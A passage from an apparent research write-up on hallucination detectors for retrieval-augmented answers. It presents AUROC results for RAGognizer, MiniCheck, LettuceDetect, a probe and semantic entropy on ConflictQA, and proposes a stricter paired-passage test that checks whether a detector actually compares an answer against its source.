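The most direct test would score the same answer against a passage that supports it and one that contradicts it. No such test seems to have been published for these detectors. The closest is an experiment by Ridder and colleagues with ConflictQA, whose passages either agree with what a model has probably learned or contradict it. The table gives AUROC for each condition and includes, for comparison, a probe that Obeso and colleagues trained to detect factual errors.

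| Detector | Passage agrees with the model's knowledge | Passage contradicts it | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.309 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.656 | 0.702 | 0.616 |

RAGognizer's score barely falls when the passage contradicts the model's knowledge. If it only detected false statements, it should have done badly there, because the true answer is then unfaithful to the passage. This is good evidence that a detector trained on hidden states can use the source. However, most answers in this dataset are short names, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name appears in the passage. The experiment also doesn't compare scores for the same answer with both passages. Ridder and colleagues' own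 dataset has prompts that differ only in whether they contain the evidence, but the models wrote a new answer to each.

A stricter test would use two passages, one giving 1889 and the other 1899, and pair each with two answers giving the same two years. Two of the four combinations would be supported and two contradictory. A detector might add a score for how odd the passage looks to a score for how false the answer looks, without comparing them. If the 1899 passage adds 1, the 1899 answer adds 2, and the 1889 versions add 0, the supported combinations score 0 and 3, and the contradictory ones score 1 and 2. The contradictory combination scores higher in only two of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC is the same for any other pair of values, so only a detector that compares the answer with the passage can beat chance within each set of four.

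Adding a third passage that gives no date would show whether the detector separates contradictions from baseless additions. Testing observers and text-based checkers this way would not require generating new answers, since both can read a finished answer alongside any passage.
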